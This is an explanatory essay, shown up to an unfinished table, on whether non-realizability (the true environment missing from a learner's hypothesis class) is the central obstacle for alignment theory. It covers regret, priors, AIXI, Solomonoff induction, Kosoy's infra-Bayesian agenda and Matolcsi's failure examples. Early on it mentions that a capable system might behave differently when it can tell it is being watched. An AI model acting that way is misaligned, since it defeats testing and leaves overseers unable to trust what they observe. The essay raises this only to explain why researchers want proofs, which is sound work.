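# Is non-realizability the central obstacle for a theory of AI alignment?

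## Hypothesis classes, priors and what it means for the truth to be missing

In learning theory, a problem is non-realizable when the process that generates a learner's data is not among the hypotheses the learner can consider. Many standard guarantees about learning assume that it is. This matters to AI alignment because an AI system in the open world has to learn about an environment far larger than itself. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of alignment, argues that a theory able to support alignment must give guarantees in non-realizable settings. She and Alexander Appel developed the infra-Bayesianism framework to provide such guarantees.

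Alignment researchers want guarantees as well as tests because a test covers only the situations someone thought to set up, and a capable system may face others after release or behave differently when it can tell it is being watched. A proof covers every situation that meets its assumptions, so its usefulness depends largely on whether the real world meets them.

### Two slot machines

Suppose a player can play one of two slot machines on each of 1,000 turns. The player knows that the left machine pays one coin half the time. The right machine is either good, paying one coin nine times in ten, or bad, paying one coin one time in ten. The player doesn't know which.

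The player is the *agent*. An *environment* is a rule that takes everything that has happened so far, including the agent's latest action, and gives probabilities for what the agent observes next. A *policy* is a rule that takes the history and gives the agent's next action, or probabilities for it. "The right machine is good" and "the right machine is bad" describe two environments, and together they form the agent's *hypothesis class*, the set of environments its learning algorithm can consider. The *prior* is the probability the agent gives each hypothesis before seeing any data, say one half each. After each observation, a Bayesian agent multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis gave to the observation, then rescales the weights to add up to one. A single payout from the right machine moves the odds on "good" from 1:1 to 9:1.

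*Regret* measures how much worse an agent does than the best policy for the environment it is in. Suppose an agent plays the right machine ten times, stays with it if it pays at least six times, and otherwise switches to the left machine for good. If the right machine is bad, the best policy is to always play left, which earns 500 coins on average. The agent's regret is about four coins, lost during the ten trials. If the right machine is good, the best policy earns 900 coins on average, and the agent's regret is less than one coin, which comes from the small chance that unlucky trials make it abandon the right machine.

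So this policy has low regret whichever hypothesis is true. Learning theorists call a class *learnable* when policies exist whose average regret per turn shrinks towards zero in every environment of the class as the agent's lifetime grows. Bandit (slot-machine) environments always form a learnable class. The proof in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* uses an agent that plays the machine with the best average so far and tries the others less and less often. Some classes are not learnable, including some with traps, which are actions whose harm the agent cannot undo.

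Suppose the casino's owner rigs the right machine to pay on the first ten plays and never again. This is a third environment, and the policy's low regret applied only to the other two. The policy stays with the right machine and earns 10 coins in 1,000 turns, while a better one would earn 505 on average.

That third environment makes the problem *non-realizable*, meaning that the true environment is not in the hypothesis class. If it were in the class, the problem would be *realizable*. Statisticians call a model or prior that leaves out the truth *misspecified*. A prior has a *grain of truth* if it gives the true environment a non-zero probability. The game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer introduced that condition in 1993 to study players who learn about each other.

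The class can't be made big enough to hold every conceivable environment, because an agent that treats them all as possible can't learn. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* points out that this follows from the no-free-lunch theorems of learning theory, and that the agent therefore has to start from some smaller set.

An *agnostic guarantee* is a weaker kind of guarantee: that a learner will do nearly as well as the best hypothesis available, whether or not any hypothesis is true. Bayesian forecasting has one. Define a forecaster's loss, in bits, as minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to what then happened. A forecast of one half has a loss of one bit, and a confident correct forecast has a loss of almost zero. The Bayesian's probability for the whole run of data is a weighted average over hypotheses, so it is at least w × p, where w is the prior weight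 of any one hypothesis and p is the probability that hypothesis gave to the data. The Bayesian's total loss is therefore at most log₂(1/w) bits more than that hypothesis's. For a hypothesis with a prior weight of one in a thousand, the difference is at most about ten bits, however long the data run. This argument about forecasts doesn't carry over directly to actions, because an agent with a different policy would have seen different data.

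### Merging of opinions

A grain of truth gives much more than this. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the merging-of-opinions theorem in 1962. Suppose a forecaster's prior gives positive probability to every event that has positive probability under the true process, which a grain of truth ensures. Then, with probability one, the largest gap between the forecaster's probability and the true probability of any future event goes to zero as the data come in. This includes events that depend on the whole infinite future.

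The proof in QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online economics lecture, tracks the ratio of the data's probability under the true process to its probability under the forecaster's beliefs. Under the theorem's condition, this ratio converges to a finite positive limit as data accumulate. If the forecasts kept missing the truth by a wide margin, new data would keep moving the ratio.

The theorem does not require the environment to be stationary. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) stress in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that the true environment may include other agents that are themselves learning, and the theorem still applies as long as the prior has a grain of truth.

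For an agent that acts, though, the theorem covers only the data that the agent's own policy produces. Beliefs about actions the agent never takes may stay wrong forever. In the slot machine example, imagine that the right machine is good but the agent's prior gives that hypothesis only 1%, and that the agent discounts the future so that only about the next fifty turns matter to it. By the agent's estimate, playing the right machine once would lose about 0.39 coins, and even if that play revealed for certain whether the machine is good, the expected gain would be only about 0.2. So the agent plays left every time. It forecasts the left machine's payouts perfectly and its prior has a grain of truth, but it never finds out that it is forgoing 0.4 coins a turn.

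Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, describe a more serious version, in which one wrong action can cause a permanent loss. An agent that acts optimally by its own beliefs then avoids whatever it thinks is dangerous, so it explores too little to correct a mistaken prior. Realizability is therefore not enough for good behaviour, even in the classical theory.

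### One rule and three coins

When the truth is missing from the hypothesis class, the harm depends on how it is missing. The coin example in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* illustrates this. A forecaster watches an endless sequence of coin flips and assumes that the flips are independent, that the coin has some fixed bias, and that all biases are equally likely at the start. Bayes' rule then reduces to Laplace's rule of succession, which gives the probability that the next flip lands heads as (heads + 1)/(flips + 2). This probability is 1/2 before any flips and rises to 4/5 if the first three flips all land heads.

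If the coin is biased, the forecaster learns the bias. For a coin that lands heads 65% of the time, its forecast approaches 0.65.

Even in this easy case, a prior spread smoothly over all biases has, strictly speaking, no grain of truth. The true coin is in the hypothesis class, but the prior gives probability zero to any exact bias, including 0.65. As QuantEcon explains, the event "the long-run share of heads is exactly 0.65" is certain under the true process and has probability zero under the prior. The merging theorem therefore does not apply, though it would if the prior put positive probability on exactly 0.65. Forecasts of the entire infinite future never merge with the truth, but forecasts of the next flip still converge to it, by the law of large numbers. The theorem's condition is thus stricter than useful learning requires, at least when the class contains hypotheses arbitrarily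 close to the truth.

Now suppose the flips strictly alternate, starting with heads. No fixed bias describes this pattern. The rule's output converges to 1/2, which is the best any fixed bias can do and a tolerable approximation for many purposes. It is less tolerable for someone who has to bet, because after every odd-numbered flip there has been one more head than tails, so the rule leans very slightly towards heads when the next flip is always tails.

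In the third sequence the outcomes come in blocks that double in length: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on.

| Block just ended | Flips so far | Heads so far | Rule's probability for the outcome just seen | What comes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 head | 1 | 1 | 2/3 ≈ 0.67 | 2 tails |
| 2 tails | 3 | 1 | 3/5 = 0.60 | 4 heads |
| 4 heads | 7 | 5 | 6/9 ≈ 0.67 | 8 tails |
| 8 tails | 15 | 5 | 11/17 ≈ 0.65 | 16 heads |
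| 16 heads | 31 | 21 | 22/33 ≈ 0.67 | 32 tails |
| 32 tails | 63 | 21 | 43/65 ≈ 0.66 | 64 heads |

At the end of each block, the rule gives a probability of about 2/3 to the outcome that is about to stop appearing. It then takes about a third of the next block to get back to even odds, which is 11 flips in the block of 32, 21 in the block of 64 and 43 in the block of 128. More data never helps, because its probability of heads swings between roughly 1/3 and 2/3 forever, with each swing twice as long as the last.

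The agnostic guarantee holds throughout. Over the first 63 flips, the best fixed bias in hindsight has a total loss of about 58 bits, compared with about 61 for Laplace's rule and 63 for saying "one half" every time. A forecaster who had spotted the doubling would have had almost no loss. Doing nearly as well as the best available hypothesis is worth little when every available hypothesis is poor, and this class leaves out a very simple pattern.

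### An agent with every computable hypothesis

A richer class would have captured the doubling blocks. The natural limit of enlarging the class is one that contains every pattern a computer could generate, and Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior for it. The Solomonoff prior gives each hypothesis a weight of 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the hypothesis's predictions. Every computable hypothesis therefore gets some weight, and simpler ones get more.

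In 2000 Marcus Hutter turned this into an ideal agent called AIXI. It holds a Solomonoff-style prior over all computable environments (and some that a computer can only approximate from below), updates by Bayes' rule, and at each turn takes the action with the highest expected reward over its whole future. Nobody can run AIXI because it needs unlimited computation, but it is useful as a definition of an extremely capable learner. Its prior has a grain of truth for any computable world.

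AIXI is not computable, however. A program can compute increasingly accurate lower bounds on AIXI's predictions, but it cannot determine how close they are, and choosing the best action requires more than such bounds. An environment that contains an AIXI agent therefore lies outside AIXI's hypothesis class. Meulemans and colleagues point out that when two AIXI agents meet, neither has a grain of truth about the other, so the merging theorem no longer applies and their predictions need not converge.

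More computing power does not solve this problem, which affects agents of any size. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives two reasons. An agent cannot contain a model of a world that is bigger than the agent and includes it. And if an agent had a complete model of itself, it could adopt a policy of doing the opposite of what the model predicts, which is a contradiction. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! a Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, reach a similar conclusion from practical machine learning. They represent an agent as a program running inside a larger computation and show that the agent is constrained relative to its world whatever its capacity.

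Adding the missing hypothesis by hand isn't a simple fix either. If one player's class leaves out the other's strategy, a designer can add it, but this changes the first player's beliefs and so its best strategy, which may now be missing from the other player's class. A stable solution has to meet two conditions at once. Each player's beliefs must cover whatever strategies in the class the others might use, and the best strategy given those beliefs must itself belong to the class. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) state these conditions formally in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*.

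A small class can contain the best response to any mixture of its members. Leike and colleagues give the example of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Suppose the class contains only strategies of the form "cooperate until turn t, or until the other player defects, then defect forever". The best response to any mixture of these has the same form, so the class contains it. If the class also includes tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move, the best response falls outside the class.

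## What Kosoy claims, and three ways to read it

In the prisoner's dilemma, adding tit for tat to a class of strategies puts the best response outside the class. Kosoy's argument concerns the case where the environment is the whole world. She states it most compactly in a reply to a reader in the comments under *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*. For the real world to be realizable, there would have to be a hypothesis class that people can specify in practice, that an agent can learn with feasible resources, and that contains an exact description of the universe. Kosoy finds it "extremely implausible" that any class meets all three conditions, and concludes that non-realizability is unavoidable.

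### Why the conditions conflict

Any two of the conditions are easy to meet. The class of all computable environments takes one line to specify and contains the universe if the universe is computable, but no agent can learn it because it includes traps. A class containing only the true universe leaves nothing to learn, but nobody knows enough to specify it. Slot-machine environments are easy to specify and learn, but they don't include the universe.

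Kosoy argues that people build learning agents because they can't tailor a small class to our universe. They want the agent to know many things they don't know themselves, and coding in what they do know would take too much work. So the class has to be very broad and can't contain much information about the universe in advance.

A broad class is hard to learn, however. Kosoy (2023) explains why in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, a status report on her research programme. An agent that can learn a class of environments ends up acting almost optimally in whichever one it is in, so a near-optimal policy must be feasible to compute for every hypothesis in the class. Kosoy adds that this usually makes the hypothesis itself feasible to simulate. The classes for which efficient algorithms exist are narrower still. A typical one contains Markov decision processes with few states. (A Markov decision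 process is an environment that moves between states, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the agent's action.) Even a world of 100 objects, each with two possible states, has 2^100 states, or about 10^30.

The agent can't simulate the universe in this way, because the agent is part of it. An agent can't hold a complete hypothesis about anything more computationally complex than itself, a limit called *irreflexivity*. If an agent performs a billion operations each turn, the world performs more than a billion in the same time, because the agent's operations are only part of what happens in it. The agent couldn't keep pace with the world step by step even if it gave all its computing power to one hypothesis, and in practice it has to divide that power among many.

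None of this yet shows that alignment needs new mathematics. Learning theorists have studied non-realizable problems for decades and usually handle them with agnostic guarantees. The argument therefore also needs the premise that existing guarantees don't cover agents that act. Diffractor (Appel's pen name) and Vanessa made this point in 2020 in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. They found classical results for learners that only predict, but few for reinforcement learning, where an agent's actions affect its observations and rewards.

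Kosoy and Pathak (2026) explain in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* that even in supervised learning, where the task is to predict labels from labelled examples, some natural problems are easy when realizable but computationally intractable in the agnostic version. In reinforcement learning, the agnostic version usually needs an infeasible amount of data, however fast the computer. For slot-machine problems, a learner can compete with the best policy in a finite class, but its regret grows with the square root of the number of policies, so a class 10,000 times larger means 100 times the regret.

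### Learning without simulating

Kosoy was replying to a reader who had questioned the step from learning to simulating. In the reader's example, a learner has to identify an unknown function that takes a graph (a set of points with lines between some of them) and returns a whole number. The learner has two hypotheses, one that the function returns the size of the graph's largest clique (a group of points with a line between every two) and the other that it returns the size of the largest independent set (a group with no lines between any two). Computer scientists know no efficient way to compute either number for large graphs in general. But the learner can find out which hypothesis is right by asking for the function's value on a single graph of, say, 50 points with a line between every two. The answer is 50 if the function measures cliques and 1 if it measures independent sets.

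The reader concluded that the difficulty of learning must depend on the whole class, not on how hard each hypothesis is to compute. Kosoy agreed, but called the point "mostly immaterial". She replied that people rarely find a class, outside contrived examples, that is feasible to learn but contains hypotheses that are infeasible to evaluate.

That reply rests on experience, not a theorem. Kosoy's own definition of learning suggests a stronger reply. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, an agent has learned a fact when its behaviour is optimal given that fact. By this definition, the graph learner hasn't finished learning after one question. It knows which function it faces, but if it then had to bet on the function's value for a large, tangled graph, it would be no better able to calculate that value than before.

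Even so, some environments are easy to act in but infeasible to simulate. Imagine a room with two levers, one of which gives a reward, and a screen showing the results of a calculation far too hard for the agent. The agent can find the right lever and ignore the screen. This is presumably why Kosoy writes that learnable hypotheses are only "usually" feasible to simulate. The example gives little support to realizability, though, because the agent succeeds with a hypothesis about the levers only. Diffractor and Vanessa propose to build on this kind of case. They want good behaviour to follow from the assumption that the environment has some easily computed properties, without assuming anything about the rest.

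Kosoy describes another way around the simulation limit. An agent can write down the hypothesis "the external world behaves according to program P" without being able to run P. If the world is computable, some hypothesis of this form describes it exactly, and she accepts that the non-realizability of the external world "can in principle be circumvented" this way. But the agent then needs beliefs about what P would output. No computer can work out the full truth about what programs output, so the agent's hypothesis class leaves out part of mathematics even though it contains the right physics. Kosoy therefore regards this setting as non-realizable too.

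### Necessity, root and priority

If Kosoy is right that the exact truth will always be missing from an agent's hypotheses, readers can draw three different conclusions about alignment research. The necessity thesis is that no adequate alignment theory can assume realizability. The root thesis is that several other puzzles about agents are really cases of non-realizability: how an agent should reason about a world it is part of, about itself, about others who predict it, and about groups of agents. The priority thesis is that researchers should solve non-realizability first.

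Some of these theses could be true and others false. An alignment theory might have to handle non-realizability and still need separate answers to the other puzzles. Even if those puzzles are all cases of non-realizability, researchers might do best to start with one of the cases, as mathematicians often do with a hard general problem. The priority thesis also depends on how urgent and tractable the rival problems are, which an argument about hypothesis classes can't establish.

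The necessity thesis also has a gap. Kosoy's third condition requires an *exact* description of the universe. It is easy to agree that no usable class contains one, but an inexact description might be good enough. Kosoy wants proofs because they reduce alignment to becoming confident in a model's assumptions. If realizability is one of those assumptions, we already know it is false, which partly closes the gap.

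So the proof wouldn't apply as it stands, but the system wouldn't necessarily behave badly. In the coin example, a forecaster with the wrong hypothesis class did tolerably on strictly alternating flips but never recovered on the doubling blocks. The necessity thesis also requires that a theory built on realizability can't be fixed by adding a limit on how much damage results when the true environment is just outside the hypothesis class.

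### Kosoy's statements from 2018 to 2026

When Kosoy first set out her learning-theoretic agenda in 2018, she listed four flaws in AIXI: irreflexivity, traps, the assumption that the environment can't alter the agent's program, and poor handling of decision puzzles that involve predictors. She considered solving irreflexivity a key step towards a mathematical definition of general intelligence, and expected progress on self-modification and many of the decision puzzles to depend on it. This is an early form of the root thesis, and it gives irreflexivity priority only over the problems that depend on it. But she added that researchers could work on many of the problems on her list in parallel rather than in sequence.

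Diffractor and Vanessa state the necessity thesis most firmly in their 2020 introduction. They write that the setting for artificial general intelligence is "necessarily" non-realizable, because the environment is a world that contains the agent and can support even more complex agents. They compare this with Solomonoff's ideal forecaster, which, like AIXI, can't appear in its own hypotheses. They conclude that the realizable setting is "usually only a toy model".

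In 2021 Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, asked Kosoy how big a problem non-realizability is for alignment. She gave three reasons for her interest in it but didn't rank it against other problems. First, she wanted to understand what it means for a reinforcement learner to operate in a non-realizable setting. Second, she said that anyone who wants alignment to be provable in a mathematical model will have to deal with non-realizability as "one of the issues". Third, she said that the same obstacle arises in several other questions about agents. This third reason is the fullest support for the root thesis in any of her statements. The table lists the four questions she discussed in the interview.

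| Question | Where non-realizability comes in | How Kosoy describes the link |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded agency: how should an agent reason when it is a physical part of its environment? | The environment includes the agent, so it is more complex than the agent | "closely related" |
| Reflection: how should an agent reason about and improve itself? | The agent needs a model of itself, which can't be perfect | one can view it as "a special case" |
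| Prediction by others: how should an agent act when something can predict it? | The agent can't fully model whatever fully predicts it | "really a special case" |
| Multi-agent reasoning: how should agents act when each is trying to understand the other? | Two agents usually can't each have the other in their hypothesis class | "another example" of the trouble that assuming realizability causes |

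The link is strongest for prediction. In Newcomb's problem, a player can take a closed box alone or take it along with a second box that holds $1,000. A predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it expected the player to take that box alone. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* explains why the player can't have a perfect model of a perfect predictor. Such a model would include the predictor's model of the player, so the player would have a perfect model of itself, which irreflexivity rules out. No hypothesis in the player's class can therefore fully describe the situation.

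Philosophers disagree about Newcomb's problem even when they stipulate that the player knows the rules and the predictor's record. A gap in a learning agent's hypothesis class explains why the agent has trouble representing the predictor, but it doesn't by itself explain that disagreement. Kosoy told AXRP that basic infra-Bayesianism fails on a version of the problem in which the player can see into both boxes before choosing. So a method for handling non-realizability doesn't necessarily handle every puzzle that involves it.

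Embedded agency is "closely related" to non-realizability, but the two are not the same problem. In the interview, Kosoy describes embedded agency as including another kind of difficulty, that human values may concern things that never appear in a person's inputs and outputs. An agent could face this difficulty even if its hypothesis class contained the true environment. In 2023 she listed it as a separate key problem.

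A year after the first interview, in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), she described infra-Bayesianism as a theory that she and Appel devised "to solve the problem of non-realizability". That is the purpose of infra-Bayesianism, but her agenda is broader, and in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* she complained that people often conflate the two.

The 2023 report lists five key problems: computational limits, guarantees that hold in each particular environment, values about unobserved things, the agent's privileged place in its own hypotheses, and a theory of non-ideal agents. Non-realizability is the last of three subproblems under guarantees, after traps and "password guessing games". The latter are environments that are simple to describe but slow to learn because the agent has to hit on a secret code. Kosoy doesn't rank non-realizability above the other two,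 but she does say that they are faults in the way theorists define guarantees, whereas non-realizability might be a fault in the way they define the agent. She also restates the necessity thesis within this narrower area, writing that even if one assumes there are no traps, a satisfactory theory of guarantees would require a good understanding of non-realizable reinforcement learning.

Elsewhere in the same report, she gives a reason to work on non-realizability that applies equally to every other fundamental question about agents. She argues that if an AI lacks some aspect of intelligent agency that people don't understand, it is probably too weak to protect humanity from other, unaligned AIs. If the AI has that aspect, nobody understands why or how, and the AI is probably unaligned, because alignment is a small target. If this argument works, an answer to non-realizability is necessary,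 but the argument gives no reason to start there.

Kosoy's newest statement is in her 2026 paper with Vinayak Pathak. They treat alignment as a multi-agent learning problem in which AIs try to serve users while each party has only partial information about the others. They argue that realizability works only when an agent is more expressive than its environment, so it fails when the environment contains agents as powerful as the learner. They cite earlier suggestions that efficient learners for unrealizable problems are "crucial" for solving alignment, and call their own result a small step in that direction. Such learners could be crucial without being the first priority. Requiring efficiency also makes this version of the necessity thesis more demanding, since a guarantee would have to come with an algorithm that runs in a reasonable time.

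None of these texts calls non-realizability "the central obstacle" to alignment. The closest wording is in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026), which Kosoy didn't write. It describes non-realizability as "not an edge case but a central feature" of advanced agents in the real world. This claim is about how common non-realizability is, and it leaves open how much of the difficulty of alignment comes from it.

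Kosoy's choice of work is the best evidence that she accepts the priority thesis. She leads research at the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, and has published on infra-Bayesian physicalism (2021), infra-Bayesian bandits (2024) and infra-Bayesian decision-estimation theory (2025). But in 2023 she also published work on a language for hypotheses about computations, which belongs to other parts of her agenda, and her status report that year describes various problems that new researchers could take up in parallel. Tractability is also a simpler explanation for her focus, since it is a good reason to work on a problem whether or not that problem comes first. When she and Diffractor announced infra-Bayesianism in 2020, they called it a "large, and unusually tractable vein of research".

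## How a guarantee fails when the true environment is missing

Even if an agent's hypothesis class never contains the exact universe, the agent might still do well. One hope is that if it can handle a broad enough class of environments, it will also behave sensibly in environments just outside that class. David Matolcsi tests this hope with a series of small examples in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*.

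### Near-perfect inside the class

On each turn, an agent chooses between action X, which loses it no points, and action Y, which loses it one point. It knows this from the start. After each action it observes a 0 or a 1, which doesn't affect its losses. Y is a *dominated action*, meaning that another action does better whatever the agent observes, so the agent should always play X.

Suppose the hypothesis class contains only bandit environments, in which the chances of seeing a 0 or a 1 depend only on the current action. Matolcsi considers a policy that plays Y as long as the observations alternate between 0 and 1, starting with 0, and switches to X forever the first time they break that pattern.

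This policy does very well in every bandit environment. If 0 and 1 are equally likely, it plays Y on the first turn for certain, on the second with probability 1/2, on the third with probability 1/4, and so on. It therefore loses two points on average over its lifetime, and at most about 2.2 in any other bandit environment. If the lifetime is long, its regret per turn is almost zero, so the policy counts as having learned the class.

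Suppose the observations actually alternate. The policy plays Y on every turn and loses a point each time, which is the worst possible result.

In a looser version that allows some deviations from the pattern, the agent plays Y as long as, after n observations, the numbers of 0s and 1s differ by at most √n and at most √n observations repeat the one before. After 10,000 turns, this allows up to 100 repeats. Independent flips of a fair coin would produce about 5,000, so a bandit environment is still very unlikely to trigger the failure for long. An alternating environment with occasional glitches triggers it easily.

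Matolcsi admits that he finds the example somewhat contrived, since it is unclear why an agent would have this particular flaw. He suggests that research into which algorithms training tends to select might explain why it wouldn't. His doubt is reasonable, because the agent in his own proof that bandit classes are learnable favours the action with the best average so far, so it would quickly settle on X in the alternating environment.

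But the sensible agent and the absurd one both satisfy the guarantee of low regret throughout the class, so proving good behaviour outside the class requires proving something more about the algorithm.

### A bigger class and a new blind spot

An obvious repair is to add the alternating sequence to the class, which Matolcsi does by moving to the much larger class of finite-state communicating POMDPs. In a POMDP (partially observed Markov decision process), the agent can't see the state, only an observation that depends on it. "Communicating" means that the agent can always get from any state to any other, which rules out traps. Classes of such environments are always learnable, and this one includes the alternating sequence because two states are enough to produce it. An agent that learns this class must therefore play X when the observations alternate.

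The same trick works with a different sequence, though. A whole number is square-free if no square larger than 1 divides it. The sequence with a 1 at every square-free position and a 0 everywhere else begins 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1. A policy that plays Y until the observations deviate from this sequence, and X from then on, has low regret in every environment in the larger class. The policy plays Y forever in an environment that produces the square-free sequence.

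No finite-state machine can keep producing this sequence. A machine without randomness must eventually revisit a state, and from then on its output repeats with some period q. But the square-free sequence contains runs of 0s of every length. Once the output is repeating, a run of q zeros means the machine will produce zeros forever, whereas the sequence has a 1 at every prime position. A machine with random transitions can match the sequence for a while by luck, but the probability that it still matches falls towards zero.

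Enlarging the class again doesn't solve the problem for any agent that a computer can run. For any computable method of predicting the next bit, we can build a sequence by running the method and always choosing the bit to which it assigns the lower probability. The sequence is computable, and the method never does better than chance on it.

The square-free sequence is dangerous because a short rule generates it, so a real process might well follow it. Matolcsi stresses that random strings don't pose this danger. If an agent's flaw were tied to one random string of a million bits, the world would almost certainly never produce that string. The agent's hypotheses give the square-free sequence a tiny probability, as if it could arise only by chance, and an agent can do anything at all after such an improbable event and still have low average regret.

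### False promises in Morse code

A designer might ask for more than low regret and require a *Bayes-optimal* policy, which has the lowest expected loss under a given prior. Such a policy never plays a dominated action in one kind of problem, where the agent is certain that its actions don't affect its observations and at least one of its hypotheses gives nonzero probability to every finite run of observations. If the policy played a dominated action Y after some history, switching to the action X that dominates it would lower the expected loss, so the policy couldn't have been optimal.

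This guarantee holds even when the true environment is outside the class, because it covers any sequence the world produces. But it depends on the agent being certain that its actions have no influence, and few agents that act in the world should be certain of that.

Matolcsi's third example removes the certainty. Playing X still loses no points and playing Y loses one, but now each observed 1 loses the agent ten. The agent's actions don't affect the observations, so it should always play X. The agent doesn't know this, and experiments for a while without finding any connection. Then it notices that the observations spell out a message in Morse code: its actions haven't mattered so far, but if it plays Y until turn 1,000, it will see only 0s for the next 1,000 turns. The agent complies, but the promised 0s don't come. Instead, the observations spell out a new message, with an apology for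 the lie and a promise of 10,000 turns of 0s if the agent plays Y until turn 10,000.

Whether the agent keeps complying depends on its prior. Suppose that for every n the prior contains a hypothesis that the messages continue until turn 10ⁿ and that the promise made for that turn is true. Suppose also that these hypotheses have fairly high weight and that every other hypothesis makes Morse code extremely unlikely. A broken promise refutes the hypothesis that predicted it would be kept. The next hypothesis in the series predicted both the broken promise and the new message, so the agent comes to favor it. The agent never concludes that the promises are always false, because its prior gives that hypothesis too little weight.

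Discounting eventually ends the deception. Suppose the agent discounts the future by a factor γ per turn, which gives it an effective lifetime of about 1/(1 − γ) turns. In Matolcsi's simplified calculation, complying at turn t loses the agent one point now and, if the promise is true, gains it ten points at about turn 10t. An agent that gives the promise a probability of one half complies while 5 × γ^(9t) is greater than 1. It therefore stops after about 18% of its effective lifetime, or at about turn 1,800 if that lifetime is 10,000 turns. The percentage is the same for longer-lived agents, so their average regret never shrinks towards zero. If complying gained the agent 1,000 points instead of ten, it would comply for about 69% of its effective lifetime.

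No hypothesis in this agent's class contains a trap. In each, some actions have long-lasting but temporary effects, and the class is learnable. The failure therefore comes from the missing true environment, not from irreversible mistakes. The failure still requires a strange prior, as Matolcsi acknowledges. Under a prior that favours short programs, "the messages tell the truth" shouldn't have much more weight than "the messages tell the opposite of the truth".

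### What Solomonoff induction can learn from an uncomputable sequence

A theorem about the Solomonoff prior supports this more optimistic view. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) studies sequences in which each even-numbered bit copies the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits can be anything, even a sequence no computer could generate. The whole sequence may then lie outside Solomonoff's class of computable hypotheses, yet a child would soon learn to predict the even bits. Hutter had asked whether Solomonoff induction would too, and experts had failed to answer the question for six years.

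The answer depends on whether Solomonoff's method is *normalised*. Some programs eventually stop producing output, so in the original version, the probabilities of a 0 and a 1 coming next add up to less than one. The remainder is the probability that the sequence ends. A normalised version rescales the two probabilities so that they add up to one.

Lattimore and colleagues proved that the normalised version succeeds on every pattern of this kind. Their result covers any computable rule that looks at the bits so far and either predicts the next one or abstains. If the rule makes infinitely many predictions and is never wrong, then the probability that normalised Solomonoff induction gives to the correct bit converges to 1 at the positions where the rule makes predictions. Nothing is assumed about the other bits. They also constructed a sequence of copied bits on which the probability that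 the original version gives to the correct even bit does not converge to 1.

The proof compares programs that follow the data so far and then break the pattern with programs that print exactly the data so far and halt. A program in the first group in effect specifies the position where the pattern breaks, and the group's total weight is at most a constant times the second group's. Four other mathematicians have an unpublished theorem that, along any infinite sequence, the second group's share of the weight of all programs that fit the data goes to zero. So the predictor gives less and less probability to the pattern breaking at the next opportunity.

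This theorem is good evidence that a learner can succeed even when the truth is missing from its hypotheses. It also applies to practical problems such as handwriting recognition, where there may be a simple rule that takes an image to the right letter but no simple account of which images people will produce. By the theorem, the predictor can learn the rule for the labels without a correct model of the images.

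Learning is slower when only some of the bits follow a rule. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, could find no public proof of the unpublished theorem, so they proved convergence differently, for a slightly narrower set of patterns. They also measured its speed by adding up the probabilities that the predictor gives to the wrong bit. When a program of k bits generates the entire sequence, this total error is at most about 0.69k plus a constant, however long the sequence. When only the even bits follow a rule, the total error can be infinite, so the complexity of the rule does not limit it, a question that Lattimore and colleagues had left open.

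In the worst case, the total grows slowly, at a rate between roughly the logarithm of the sequence's length and the square of that logarithm. The upper bound also contains a factor of 2ᵏ, where k is now the length of a program that checks the pattern. Bauwens and Kuznetsov don't know whether a much smaller factor would be enough.

When the total is infinite, the probability of a failure at the next step can shrink to zero while the predictor still becomes convinced that a failure will happen some day. Bauwens and Kuznetsov illustrate this with two people who watch the sun rise each day, one of whom also receives a daily message from a box. The messages can lead that person to expect that the sun will one day fail to rise, though never tomorrow. But only uncomputable messages have this effect, and any computable random process produces them with probability zero. The example therefore shows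 how bad things can get, not what to expect in an ordinary environment.

A predictor can also recover the faster rate by treating the inputs as given and having hypotheses only about the labels. Its total error is then again at most about 0.69k plus a constant. This works when the designer knows in advance which parts of the data the system must predict, but it doesn't help an agent that has to find out for itself which parts of the world follow rules.

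The random version of the problem still appears to be open. Suppose each even bit is 0 with probability 80%, independently of everything else. The question is whether the predictor's probability of a 0 at even bits will converge to 80%, whatever the odd bits are. This is a special case of the first open question listed by Lattimore and colleagues. Matolcsi conjectures that it will converge but expects a proof to be hard. The 2026 results don't settle the question because they cover only patterns that fix a bit completely. Most regularities that an agent has to rely on, such as how often a medicine works, are probabilistic.

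These theorems also cover only prediction. Matolcsi doesn't know whether an agent that chose actions by Solomonoff induction would learn to play X in his Morse code example. The question makes sense only if the prior leaves out environments with traps. The prospect of a very large future reward can also affect an agent's choices even when it hardly affects a forecast. And no computer can run Solomonoff induction, while every agent that a computer can run has blind spots like the square-free sequence.

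### A fair bet against a good predictor

An agent with missing hypotheses can also lose money to an opponent who understands the agent. In an example from *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, a powerful predictor called Omega has two yes-or-no questions. The answers are independent, and each is "yes" with probability 1/2. Omega picks one question to ask Bob, a Bayesian, who can bet on "yes", bet on "no" or refuse to bet. A correct bet wins $1.10 and an incorrect one loses $1.

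Bob assumes that his bet has no influence on the true answer. He expects to win half the time and gain an average of 1/2 × 1.10 − 1/2 × 1 = $0.05 per round, so he bets. But Omega can predict both the answers and Bob's bets, and whenever possible it asks a question that Bob will get wrong. For example, if Bob would bet "yes" on either question, Omega asks one whose answer is "no", if there is one.

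| True answers to the two questions | Question Omega asks | Bob's result |
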